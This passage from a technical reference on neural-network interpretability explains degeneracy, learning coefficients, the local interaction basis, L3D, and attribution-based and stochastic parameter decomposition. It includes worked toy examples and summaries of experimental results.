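The approximation leaves out interactions between layers, so its count of effective parameters can be too high or too low. A network with two weights in series, whose output is w₂w₁x, shows both errors (the example is this reference's own). Let the inputs have an average square of 1. With both weights at 1, raising the first and lowering the second to match leaves the output unchanged, so the network has one effective parameter. The factorised Hessian gives each weight its own curvature, which gives a count of two. With both weights at 0, the behavioural loss is w₁²w₂², the cross from the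 previous section, which also has one effective parameter, but the factorised Hessian is zero and gives a count of zero.

The interaction basis uses the two matrices only to choose directions, so a wrong count need not ruin it. For each layer, the method replaces the neurons with new variables in two steps:

1. It rotates the activations to their principal components, drops directions with no variance, and rescales the rest to equal variance.
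2. It computes the gradients of the output with respect to the rescaled activations, rotates to the directions along which these gradients are largest, and drops directions in which they are always zero.

The rotation in the second step keeps the variables uncorrelated because the first step gives all remaining directions the same variance. In the reference's example, a layer has three neurons with values a, b and a + b, where a and b are uncorrelated, and the rest of the network uses only a − b. The first step reduces the three neurons to two variables, because the third neuron adds no information. The second step leaves one variable, proportional to a − b.

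The result hardly depends on how the weights are written. Multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix R and the next weight matrix by R⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged. After the first step, the old and new activations differ only by a rotation or reflection, which the second step removes. The final variables are the same up to their signs, unless two directions have equally large gradients, in which case the choice of axes for those two directions is arbitrary. In a network without nonlinearities, a local version of the basis reduces each layer to one-to-one connections.

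### Tests on toy networks and language models

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested this local version, which uses gradients with respect to the next layer instead of the final output. It is cheaper to compute, and where they compared the two versions the results were nearly the same. In one small transformer the original basis needed 131 and 82 connections in the attention and MLP layers to keep its accuracy, and the local basis needed 133 and 82. (The MLP layers of a transformer are its layers of ordinary neurons.)

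They measured the connection between two variables in adjacent layers by adding up the influence of one on the other as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, then averaging over the data. They tested how sparse the connections were by deleting the weakest ones until performance fell below a set level. A clustering algorithm then grouped the variables into modules, using the logarithms of the connection strengths, in line with the theory. Finding how few variables link two modules takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm counted connections instead. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which orders directions by how much the activations vary along them.

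The local basis had mixed results on five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. In the middle layer, it kept three directions across the five networks that apparently had no effect on later layers, while PCA kept 14. In the attention layer, it needed fewer connections than PCA to keep 99.9% accuracy in all five networks, but in the MLP layer it did so in only three. These networks represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so ideally each variable would track one frequency. On that measure, PCA did as well or better in four networks. After some tuning, the clustering separated the frequencies fairly well in one hand-picked network, but it didn't do so reliably in the others.

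Image classifiers gave clearer results. In five small networks trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, each with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, the local basis had sparser connections than PCA in every layer. In the network described in detail, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The method also isolated a single direction per layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several. Setting this direction to the average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses it to tell animals from vehicles.

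The local basis mostly lost its advantage over PCA on language models. In GPT2-small, which has 85 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80 to 95% of the connections in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the local basis had only a slight and noisy advantage. The first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning, and the connection graphs showed no evidence of modules. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, the local basis was consistently sparser than PCA in the attention and MLP layers, but the team judged that a similar gain in GPT2-small would not make a qualitative difference to interpretability work.

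The theory paper describes the toy results as sparse, modular and interpretable, which overstates them because the clustering was unreliable. The language-model results are also hard to interpret as evidence against modularity, because the method may have used an unsuitable basis. GPT2-small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a basis for it has at most 768 elements. If the model represents more features than that, no basis can give each feature its own variable. The team suspects this is why the method failed on language models.

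The hexagon from the first section, with six features in two dimensions, illustrates the problem (this analysis is the reference's own). If the features are independent and equally common, the activations vary equally in every direction of the plane, and by symmetry so do the gradients. This is the exceptional case in which the interaction basis isn't unique, so the method returns two arbitrary perpendicular axes that carry no information about the six features.

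The parts that the interaction basis yields are variables within layers, and clustering may or may not join them into modules. The method doesn't produce parameter components. The experiments tested how sparsely the variables interact but didn't measure any learning coefficients.

### Splitting weights by curvature

The K-FAC approximation can also split the weights themselves. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) applies it to MLP weight matrices to separate the weights a model uses to recite its training data word for word from those it uses to generalise. The method collects the activations that enter a matrix and the loss gradients at its output, and computes the eigenvectors of each. Pairing one eigenvector from each set gives a rank-one matrix. The product of the two eigenvalues estimates the curvature along that matrix, which is how sharply the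 loss rises when the weights change in that direction.

As an example with numbers chosen for this report, take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, whose activation eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01 and whose gradient eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1. The four rank-one pieces then have curvatures of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With suitable coefficients, they add up exactly to the original matrix, so the method does decompose it into components. But each piece pairs one of two perpendicular input directions with one of two perpendicular output directions. Features in superposition overlap, so they can't each have their own direction among the perpendicular input directions.

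The paper finds that pieces with lower curvature are more likely to take part in reciting memorised text. One plausible reason is that curvature here is averaged over the dataset, so a direction that is flat on all but one input in a thousand has an average curvature a thousand times smaller than its curvature on that input. The 2024 approach treats directions with little effect on the average loss as noise, but some of them may hold information that the network rarely needs.

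K-FAC can also help keep chosen tasks separate. In task arithmetic, one fine-tunes a model separately on several tasks and adds the resulting weight changes together, which works well only if the changes don't interfere with each other. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) uses the curvature as a training penalty to limit this interference. The separation seems robust, because cutting each K-FAC factor into eight diagonal blocks and discarding everything outside them had a negligible effect on how well the changes stayed confined to their own tasks. The parts being separated are tasks that someone chose beforehand. The experiment tests whether the effects of weight changes stay separate, and two changes could have separate effects even if the learning coefficients of the weights involved did not add.

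### Learning directions one input at a time

Averaging over the dataset hides directions that matter on only a few inputs. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, reason that a network that is degenerate over its whole training distribution probably has further free directions on any subset of the data. Their method, L3D, searches for directions in parameter space that strongly affect the network's output on some inputs and hardly affect it on the rest. They call these directions subnetworks.

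The behavioural loss can't supply the gradients for this search, because it is at its minimum at the trained weights and its gradient there is zero. L3D instead compares the output on each input x with the output y_r on another, randomly chosen input, and asks how the weights would have to change to bring the two closer or push them apart:

g = ∇_W D(f(x, W), y_r), evaluated at the trained weights

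D is a measure of the difference between outputs, such as the squared error or, for probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method learns two linear maps. V_in translates g into one number per subnetwork, and V_out translates these numbers back into a gradient over all the weights. In between, a selection step Λ keeps only the largest 10% of the numbers across a batch of inputs and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the relative error

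‖g − V_out Λ V_in g‖ / ‖g‖

so the subnetworks have to reconstruct each gradient a few at a time. A low-rank format keeps them small enough to learn.

For the squared error, g is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual outputs with respect to the weights. The Hessian of the behavioural loss is the average product of these gradients, as the section on the three sources explained. L3D therefore works with the gradients that make up that Hessian, before their products are averaged over the data. This connection is the reference's own observation.

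Chrisman and colleagues tried the method on small networks in which they expected to find particular subnetworks. The table gives three of the decompositions.

| Task of the network | Subnetworks | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce 5 features after squeezing them into 2 dimensions | 5 of rank one | 19% |
| Compute 10 weighted sums of 10 features | 10 of rank one | 6.4% |
| Square each of 5 inputs, using 4 hidden layers | 5 of rank two | 32% |

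In all three networks, each subnetwork corresponded to one input feature. In the second network, several features contribute to each output, so their subnetworks use overlapping sets of weights. Even so, the coefficients recovered from the subnetworks matched the true ones well (r² = 0.92). In a fourth network, groups of five features always occurred together. L3D could use up to eight subnetworks and used six, one for each group.

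The first network shows why working in parameter space helps with superposition. A basis for its hidden layer can have only two elements, too few for five features. But its two weight matrices together contain 20 weights, so parameter space has more than enough dimensions for five directions.

Chrisman and colleagues think much of the 32% error arises because keeping 10% of the numbers, with five subnetworks, gives the average input only half a subnetwork. They ran only brief trials on real models, with little tuning. A decomposition of one attention block in the small language model TinyStories-8M into 100 subnetworks had a relative error of 40%, though most of the subnetworks seemed to have a recognisable role, such as completing common phrases. A decomposition of a block of an image classifier had a lower error, 23%, but many subnetworks were harder to interpret and 40% were never active.

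The most relevant experiment for the degeneracy argument moved the weights of the squaring network along several subnetworks at once. If free directions interacted strongly, moving along one subnetwork would change what another does. This mostly didn't happen, and the relevant outputs changed fairly independently. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because each subnetwork has its own output. The cross term that makes learning coefficients fail to add, discussed in the previous section, is therefore close to zero from the start. The second toy network, where subnetworks share outputs, would have been a harder test.

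L3D also cannot detect every interaction, because it uses only first derivatives. In the earlier example of two weights in series, both at zero, the output w₂w₁x has zero gradient with respect to each weight, so L3D would find nothing, even though moving both weights changes the output. Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that local gradients may be a poor guide where the loss is strongly non-convex. They suspect that L3D works because large networks have more parameters than they need, and warn that a future training method might compress subnetworks so tightly that they interfere with each other, which would remove the degeneracy that L3D relies on.

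L3D finds its subnetworks without anyone choosing them, but they are directions with no natural size or sign. Christensen and Smith (2025) note in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* that L3D reconstructs gradients, while parameter decomposition reconstructs the weights. L3D's subnetworks therefore need not add up to the network, and one can't simply delete one to see what the rest would do. In the first toy network, moving the weights far enough along a subnetwork's direction did switch off its computation, but this is less straightforward in networks with more complicated loss landscapes.

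### Measuring parts chosen in advance

Another method takes the parts as given and measures how degenerate each one is. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) does this for the attention heads of two-layer transformers. Its weight-refined coefficient is the local learning coefficient computed when only one head's weights are allowed to vary. The heads start training with similar coefficients, which then diverge. By the end, heads with low coefficients carry out simple algorithms such as matching brackets, and heads with high coefficients have memorised many short word sequences.

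A data-refined version measures degeneracy on a chosen kind of text. Braun and colleagues point out that this method starts from a given subset of the data, whereas parameter decomposition has to find the inputs on which a direction is free. Neither version of the measure would reveal a mechanism spread over parts of several heads unless someone already suspected it and selected the right weights.

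Work since 2025 has added susceptibilities, the subject of *Structural Inference* (2025). A susceptibility measures how a quantity tied to a chosen part of the network, averaged over nearby low-loss weights, responds to a small change in the mix of data, such as a little more computer code. *Patterning* (2026) treats the local learning coefficient as one coordinate of a network's structure and uses susceptibilities to connect changes in the data to changes in such coordinates. Because a susceptibility is a first-order response, the responses to two small changes in the data add by construction, but this does not show whether the contributions of two parts of the network add.

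Learning coefficients for separate parts aren't enough to answer that question either, as four small examples show (the calculations are this reference's own). Each example has two weights, and the table compares the coefficients when each weight varies alone with the coefficient when both vary together.

| Behavioural loss | First weight alone | Second weight alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
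| w₁² + w₂², at (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (w₁ + w₂)², at (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (w₁w₂ − 1)², at (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂², at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The separate coefficients add up to the joint coefficient only for the first pair. In the second and third, one weight can compensate for the other, so the separate coefficients count the same constraint twice. In the last, which is the cross again, the separate coefficients don't reflect the constraint at all. Two attention heads could interact in either of these ways, and their individual coefficients would not distinguish them from independent heads.

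A direct test would estimate a coefficient for each head in a pair and one for both heads together. If the joint coefficient is lower than the sum of the individual ones, the heads can compensate for each other, and if it is higher, moving one head restricts how the other can move. Both effects can occur in the same pair and cancel, so a difference of zero would not prove that the heads are independent.

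## Attribution-based decomposition and the difference between one input and the whole dataset

A learning coefficient for a pair of attention heads describes them over a whole dataset. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, instead looks for parts that the network doesn't need on a given input. APD learns these parts, rather than a researcher or the architecture defining them.

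### Three losses

APD begins with C random vectors, P₁ to P_C, each with one entry for every weight it decomposes. Training adjusts these vectors to minimize three losses, one each for faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the network's weights θ* and the sum of the components. APD could treat biases as an extra column of each weight matrix, but for simplicity Braun and colleagues put them in a separate component that is always active.

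Minimality is harder. Finding the smallest set of components that reproduces an output would mean running the network once for every possible combination, and with 130 components, the number in one of the experiments, there are more than 10³⁹ combinations. APD therefore estimates each component's importance from gradients. It runs the network on an input x, computes the gradient of each of the d outputs with respect to the weights, and gives component c the attribution

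A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o (∇f_o(x, θ*) · P_c)² )

The dot product estimates how much output o would change if one subtracted P_c from the weights. The rest of the formula takes the root mean square of the d estimates.

APD then keeps only the components with the largest attributions, adds them up to get a new weight vector κ(x), and runs the network a second time with these weights. The minimality loss is the difference between the two outputs,

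D(f(x, θ*), f(x, κ(x)))

where D can be the squared error or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lowering it trains the selected components to do the whole job on x by themselves. The selection covers a batch of inputs at once. With k = 1.28 components per input and 256 inputs, APD keeps roughly the 328 largest attributions in the batch, so some inputs get several components and others may get none. In some experiments the second run also has to reproduce some of the hidden activations, because the components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

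Faithfulness and minimality alone have a trivial solution. Sharkey describes it in an interview with the podcast host Filan, in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*: a single component equal to the entire network adds up to the right weights, and every input needs only that one component. The simplicity loss exists to prevent this. Ideally it would count the ranks of all the matrices in the active components, but rank jumps from one whole number to the next and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow. APD instead penalises

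Σ |σ|^p, with p between 0 and 1

summed over the singular values σ of those matrices, which are the strengths of the rank-one pieces that make up a matrix. This is a power of the Schatten norm. Take p = 1/2 as an example. A matrix with one singular value of 1 costs 1, while a matrix of the same overall size with two equal singular values costs 1.68, so the penalty favours low rank.

A component that can reproduce the network's output on an input by itself isn't necessarily a mechanism of the original network. Braun and colleagues give a counterexample that starts with C expert networks, each specialised in one task, and adds to each 1/C of the difference between θ* and the experts' sum. The resulting components add up to θ* exactly, and any given input needs only one of them, yet they may have nothing to do with how the original network works. The paper therefore also gives a stricter definition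 of "inactive", which requires that the inactive components can be removed gradually and in any combination without changing the output at any point along the way. APD doesn't test this condition during training and relies on the attributions to indicate whether it holds.

### What an attribution measures

An attribution is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing a component. It is calculated as if the slope of the output at the trained weights stayed the same until the component was completely removed. This is exact if the output is linear in the weights, but networks with several layers multiply weights together. If both weights and the input equal 1 in the earlier network, w₂w₁x, removing the component (1, 1), which is the whole network, lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient is also (1, 1), so the attribution is 2, twice the true effect (this reference's own calculation).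 Braun and colleagues mention that attributions can also be too small, because when the softmax in an attention head is saturated, the gradients are close to zero even for components that matter.

The attribution also has a direct relation to the behavioural loss, which another short derivation of the reference's own makes plain. Suppose one removes a fraction t of component c. To first order, each output changes by t times the dot product in the formula, so the behavioural loss on input x alone is about

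t² · d · A_c(x)²

An attribution of zero therefore means that P_c is a free direction on that input, at least to this order. Averaging the expression over the training inputs gives the behavioural loss of the 2024 theory, and the average of A_c(x)² is proportional to the curvature of that loss along P_c, as given by its Hessian. The 2024 theory searches for directions in which this average is zero or very small, while APD, like L3D, uses the value on each input and searches for directions in which it is zero on most inputs and large on a few.

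### Evidence of descent

Braun, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and Mendel co-wrote both the APD paper and the 2024 degeneracy paper. According to the APD paper's statement of contributions, though, Sharkey had the idea of decomposing the parameters into sparsely used directions and suggested the initial forms of the three losses. Bushnaq, with input from Mendel, developed the attribution-based minimality loss and the description-length framing. Heimersheim and Mendel looked for flaws in the claim that directions in parameter space correspond to individual computations.

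In section 6.8, the paper acknowledges that APD draws on two strands of degeneracy research. The first is an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018), who trained networks by adjusting only the coefficients of a fixed, random set of directions in parameter space. APD also learns the directions. The second is singular learning theory, which measures degeneracy over the whole data distribution, whereas APD finds directions that are degenerate on a subset of the data. The paper's introduction gives the example of a vector that stores the fact that the sky is blue. That vector would be degenerate on every input that doesn't require the fact.

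Ranks depend on how a network divides its computation into layers, so APD may rate a mechanism spread over two layers as more complex than the same mechanism in one. Braun and colleagues speculate that future work could fix this by measuring simplicity with some variation of the weight-refined learning coefficient, the measure of degeneracy that the previous section described for attention heads.

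Other statements by the authors suggest different motivations. In the interview with Filan, Sharkey says that the paper was "born out of two lines of thinking". His own came from dissatisfaction with sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. He describes Bushnaq's only as a potential area of research that might provide a foundation for decomposing networks. Degeneracy would fit that description, but so would the theory of computation in superposition, which the paper says it builds on. When Apollo Research announced the method, it explained the motivation without mentioning degeneracy. In a reply to a reader there, one of the authors writes that the work was informed by observations from a range of areas, all suggesting that mechanisms combine linearly in weight space. The paper cites neither the 2024 degeneracy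 paper nor the one on the local interaction basis.

Braun and colleagues acknowledge degeneracy research in general as an inspiration, and any more specific link is a reader's inference. One could reasonably infer that APD was meant to overcome the interaction basis's trouble with superposition, since a layer's dimensions don't limit the number of parameter components. But Braun and colleagues make this argument against standard matrix factorisations and don't present APD as a repair of their own earlier method.

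### Free on one input, fixed on average

The difference between one input and the whole dataset affects the learning coefficient, as the following derivation, which is this report's own, shows. Suppose a network has two weights and one output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1 after training. The training data consist of two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If w₁ changes by a and w₂ by b, the behavioural loss is a² on the first input and b² on the second.

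By APD's standards this network decomposes perfectly. The components (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the weights, each has rank one, and each input needs only one of them. Each input also has a free direction, since b has no effect on the first and a has none on the second. But the average loss is

L_B = (a² + b²)/2

which has no free direction at all. Its learning coefficient is λ = 1, the highest value possible for two weights near a minimum of a smooth loss. An average of non-negative losses is zero only where every one of them is zero, so a direction is free for the whole dataset only if it is free on each input.

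Sparse use therefore doesn't make the averaged loss degenerate, and the loss can be degenerate without sparse use. The earlier example network with output (w₁ + w₂)x has a λ of only 1/2, but it performs just one computation, which is needed for every non-zero input.

Free directions on a single input are also very common. One of APD's test networks has 100 outputs and 100,000 trainable weights, which connect 50 neurons to and from a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. To second order, a single input can constrain at most one direction in parameter space per output, so at least 99,900 directions remain free. All the inputs together can constrain at most 10,000 directions, because the task uses only 100 of the stream's 1,000 dimensions. Any network with many more weights than outputs has many free directions on each input, whether or not it consists of separate mechanisms. A decomposition is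 informative because one fixed set of simple components has to account for every input.

Although sparse use doesn't lower λ, it can make learning coefficients add up. Suppose that the training inputs fall into two groups, and that near the trained weights the output depends only on θ₁ for one group and only on θ₂ for the other. If the groups make up fractions q₁ and q₂ of the data, the behavioural loss is

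L_B = q₁L₁(θ₁) + q₂L₂(θ₂)

Constant factors don't affect λ, so the sum rule gives λ = λ₁ + λ₂. This holds even if both parts write to the same output, because the cross term vanishes when no input involves both parts.

The result requires the two groups of parameters to be separate coordinates, or to become separate after a linear change of coordinates. It also requires that no input depend on both groups. Finally, changing θ₂ must have no effect on the first group of inputs for any θ₁ near the trained value, not only at the trained value itself. Otherwise θ₁ and θ₂ could interact as w₁ and w₂ do in the loss w₁²w₂².

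APD's strict definition of inactivity covers only part of this last condition. It only considers removing components, which moves the weights along the vectors P_c, while λ depends on movement in every direction of parameter space. So even a perfect decomposition doesn't guarantee everything the sum rule requires. A little leakage between components is harmless, though. If the losses on the two inputs are (a + ηb)² and (b + ηa)², λ is still 1 for any η strictly between −1 and 1.

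At a finite tolerance, a rarely used component can still look free. Suppose that only a fraction q of the inputs use b, so that the loss is (1 − q)a² + qb², and that both changes can range from −1 to 1. At tolerances up to q, the network has two effective parameters. Above q, and as long as ε stays below 1 − q, the count is

2 arcsin r / (arcsin r + r√(1 − r²)), where r = √(q/ε)

The count for a component used on one input in a hundred is 2 at ε = 0.01, 1.22 at ε = 0.02 and 1.03 at ε = 0.1. At the looser tolerances, such a component would therefore qualify as noise under the older theory.

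This means that sparse use can provide the additivity the 2024 argument needed, but it gives training no reason to prefer sparsely used parts. In the two-weight network, each component adds its full share to λ no matter how rarely inputs use it. APD's minimality term instead targets the number of components used per input, and Filan asks why it doesn't target the total. If one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, the method counts three for each, although the network has six. Sharkey answers that a small total is also desirable and that training should produce it. If the network really uses the same mechanisms on both inputs, the two sets of components will move towards those mechanisms and merge. Filan notes that this answer assumes there is a true decomposition to find, and Sharkey says he hasn't made up his mind about that.

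### Features in superposition

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One was a version of the toy model of superposition that compresses five features into two dimensions and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each column of W holds the direction for one feature. If only feature c is active, setting every other column to zero barely changes the output, because interference between features mostly stays below the ReLU's threshold. The natural components are therefore five rank-one matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition, the usual way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, gives only two because W has rank 2.

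APD found all five. The cosine of the angle between each column of W and the matching column of the component closest to it in direction averaged 0.998, where 1 means identical directions. In a larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions, the average was 0.996.

The lengths matched less well. The learned columns were on average 0.893 times as long as the originals in the small network and 0.935 times as long in the large one. Since the components still add up to W, the missing part of each column must be in components that mainly serve other features. Braun and colleagues suspect that the components include small parts of each other's mechanisms because these are needed to reproduce the interference in the network's output. The small network was also difficult to decompose, and the method worked only when they computed attributions from the sum of the components instead of from the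 original network, a change that didn't help elsewhere.

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

The network with 50 neurons and 100 outputs was a harder test. It has to turn each of 100 inputs x_i, which range from −1 to 1 and are mostly zero, into x_i + ReLU(x_i). The residual stream passes the x_i through, so the 50 neurons have to supply 100 ReLU functions, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation. They gave APD 130 components because some become inactive on every input during training and stay that way.

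APD learned a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used largely the same neurons for its function as the original network did. The team then removed half of the components at random. The error rose only a little when they spared the components responsible for the active inputs, but it rose sharply when they removed those too. This tests the strict definition of inactivity directly, since it removes many components together, but only partially, since it removes each one completely.

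Some components also carried part of a second function, so removing them hurt performance on samples that did not seem to need them. When APD selected an average of 1.28 components per sample, it spread some functions over several components, and using only one of them gave large errors. At 1 per sample this happened less often, but more components took on two complete functions. This trade-off arises because the number of active inputs varies. Each input is non-zero with a probability of 1%, so a sample has one active input on average, but by this reference's calculation 26% of samples have two or more. Even this toy network therefore fails to meet the condition that no sample uses two components.

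With its neurons split into two layers of 25, the network computed each function across both layers. APD, given 200 components, again found one for each function, and each of these used neurons in both layers, but more components than before represented two functions. Limiting each component to rank one in every weight matrix almost removed this problem, because a component needs a higher rank to compute two functions in full.

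In another test, Braun and colleagues built a network by hand to compute four trigonometric functions, each with its own ten neurons. APD assigned most of the weights to the right function, but some output weights ended up in the wrong component, and the published result is the best of many runs. Small changes to the training settings often led to very different results. This sensitivity and the memory needed for full-size components made the method practical only for toy networks.

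### The dispute over compressed computation

The 50-neuron network was meant to show that APD can separate computations that share neurons. That depends on the network computing more functions than it has neurons, which *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* calls into question. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the APD paper, supervised this work.

The evidence for compressed computation was the network's low error. A network that computes 50 of the ReLU functions perfectly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network has an error of about 0.06, and it treats all 100 functions roughly alike.

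*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to the residual stream. The network represents its 100 inputs as random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so each input leaks into the other outputs. The neurons can lower the error by cancelling some of this mixing, without computing any additional ReLU functions. The paper separates the two parts of the task and finds that the advantage grows with the amount of mixing and vanishes without it. When the team took a trained network and continued training it on a task without mixing, its error rose to the level of the simple solution or above.

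Braun and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They suspected that the network depended less on sparse inputs than true computation in superposition should, and chose the term "compressed computation" to avoid confusing the two. The challenge weakens the claim that the 100 functions are the network's true mechanisms. If much of what the neurons do is cancel leakage, a decomposition into 100 ReLU functions may partly reflect what the researchers expected to find. The challenge doesn't show that APD misdescribed the weights, since the components still match how the network uses its neurons for each input. The superposition results don't depend on this network, but they concern how a network represents features and provide little evidence about computation.

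Computation in superposition does seem to arise in ordinary training. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), which studies how many logical functions a given number of neurons can compute in parallel, reports that other work later found one of its proposed mechanisms in small trained networks. Researchers have since fixed the 50-neuron test. They removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which more heavily penalises large errors such as those from ignoring half of the functions. The resulting network computes all 100 functions about equally well, using a different combination of five to seven neurons for each. The researchers plan to use this network to test parameter decomposition because its mechanism is now largely understood.

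## Stochastic and adversarial ablation: components that can be removed in any combination

Under APD's strict definition, inactive components can be removed in any combination without changing the output, but APD's training doesn't enforce this. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in June 2025, trains for it by removing random amounts of many components at once. Its April 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

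### Two components that can replace each other

APD's gradient-based attributions can miss a component that has a backup. Suppose that the correct output on some input is 1. One component writes 1 to the output, and a backup component adds whatever is missing. If one removes a fraction u₁ of the first component and u₂ of the backup, the first writes 1 − u₁ and the backup adds (1 − u₂)u₁. The output is then 1 − u₁u₂, and the behavioural loss on this input is

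u₁²u₂²

This example is original to this reference and is used throughout the section. Removing either component alone doesn't change the output, but removing both takes it from 1 to 0. With the fraction of each component removed as the coordinates, this gives the same cross-shaped landscape as before. The formula is symmetric in the two components, so tests that only remove components can't show which one is the backup.

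At the trained weights, where u₁ and u₂ are both zero, the slope of the output with respect to either fraction is zero, so both components get an attribution of zero. But if APD left them both out, the output would be completely wrong.

Similarly, in language models, later parts of the network sometimes compensate for a part that researchers have removed. Bushnaq and colleagues mention this self-repair as one reason a component can be causally important for an output even if the output would stay the same without it.

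### Learned importances and random masks

SPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads the incoming activations along the direction V_c and writes its result along U_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank.

For each subcomponent and input, the method learns a causal importance g between 0 and 1. In the toy experiments, a very small network for each subcomponent computes g from a single number, the strength of the activations along V_c. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

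m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. An importance of 0.95 allows the removal of at most 5%.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD.
- The stochastic reconstruction loss is the difference between the outputs of the original and the masked network. One random draw of the masks per training step is enough.
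- The layerwise reconstruction loss measures the same difference with masks in only one layer at a time, which makes it less noisy.
- The importance minimality loss is the sum of |g|^p over all subcomponents, for some positive p.

The minimality loss pushes every importance towards zero, and the reconstruction losses push an importance back up where removing the subcomponent would change the output. Because the masks are random, a subcomponent with an importance of zero is still partly present in most runs, so training can correct the importance if it is wrong. APD had no such correction for components it left out.

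SPD also needs no separate simplicity loss, since every subcomponent has rank one. APD's simplicity loss shrank the components, which conflicted with faithfulness. SPD penalises only the importances, so shrinking the weights doesn't lower the penalty. Splitting a necessary subcomponent in two doesn't lower it either, because both halves are necessary and each has an importance near 1.

### A flat box on every input

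The reconstruction losses approximate a condition that would take infinitely many runs to check, namely that the output stays the same for every possible choice of the values r. The fraction removed from subcomponent c is

u_c = 1 − m_c = (1 − g_c)(1 − r_c)

and it can range from 0 to 1 − g_c independently of the other fractions. The allowed weights therefore form a box in parameter space. The trained weights sit at one corner, and each subcomponent with an importance below 1 contributes an edge. The condition is that the behavioural loss on that input is zero throughout the box.

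In the terms of the 2024 theory, each edge of the box is a free direction on that input, and if the box is flat, these directions don't interact (this is this report's own interpretation). The 2024 argument had to assume this lack of interaction between separate modules, whereas SPD requires it of the components on each input.

Testing the whole box matters because simpler tests miss different problems. Removing components one at a time would miss the backup problem. Removing all the supposedly unimportant ones together would miss a case that Bushnaq and colleagues describe in the VPD paper, in which two components have opposite effects on the output and cancel. If each effect has size 1, the loss is (u₁ − u₂)², which is zero when both are removed.

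| Behavioural loss | One removed | Both removed | What a flat box requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁²u₂² (backup) | 0 | 1 | g = 1 for one component |
| (u₁ − u₂)² (cancellation) | 1 | 0 | g = 1 for both components |

In the backup example, the largest loss in the box is (1 − g₁)²(1 − g₂)². It is zero only if one importance is 1, and the minimality loss then drives the other to 0. The losses don't determine which component gets the 1, so the choice may depend on the random initialization.

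The box condition also limits the learning coefficient for a single input, by another derivation of the reference's own. Suppose that a flat box has k linearly independent edges in an N-dimensional parameter space. Close to the box, the loss grows at most as the square of the distance from it. The low-loss volume is then at least some constant times ε^((N−k)/2), so

λ ≤ (N − k)/2

If the only parameters are the fractions removed from the two components, N = 2. In the backup example, one component keeps an importance of 1, so k = 1 and the limit is 1/2, which is the correct value for the cross. Counting both components as removable would have given zero, the same mistake as counting by the rank of the Hessian. For the cancelling pair, k = 0 and the limit is 1, although λ is 1/2. Removing equal amounts of both components leaves the loss unchanged, but no edge of the box runs in that direction.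 A flat box therefore never overstates the degeneracy on an input, but it can understate it.

Like APD's strict definition, the condition covers only the removal of components. Unlike local degeneracy, it follows each removal all the way to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues point out this difference when they name singular learning theory as a partial inspiration. The condition also constrains the description of the network, not the network itself. The backup still interacts with the component it can replace, but an importance of 1 excludes that interaction from the box. Components that are active together may interact freely, as the next section discusses.

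### Results on the toy networks

SPD recovered the toy models of superposition almost exactly. The table compares the learned components with the columns of the true weight matrix.

| Network | Method | Cosine with true column | Length relative to true column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
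| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

In the smaller network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available and used five, one per feature. The other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two halves of each network. APD failed on the modified small network, but SPD found the same five subcomponents as before, plus two that add up to the 2 × 2 identity matrix.

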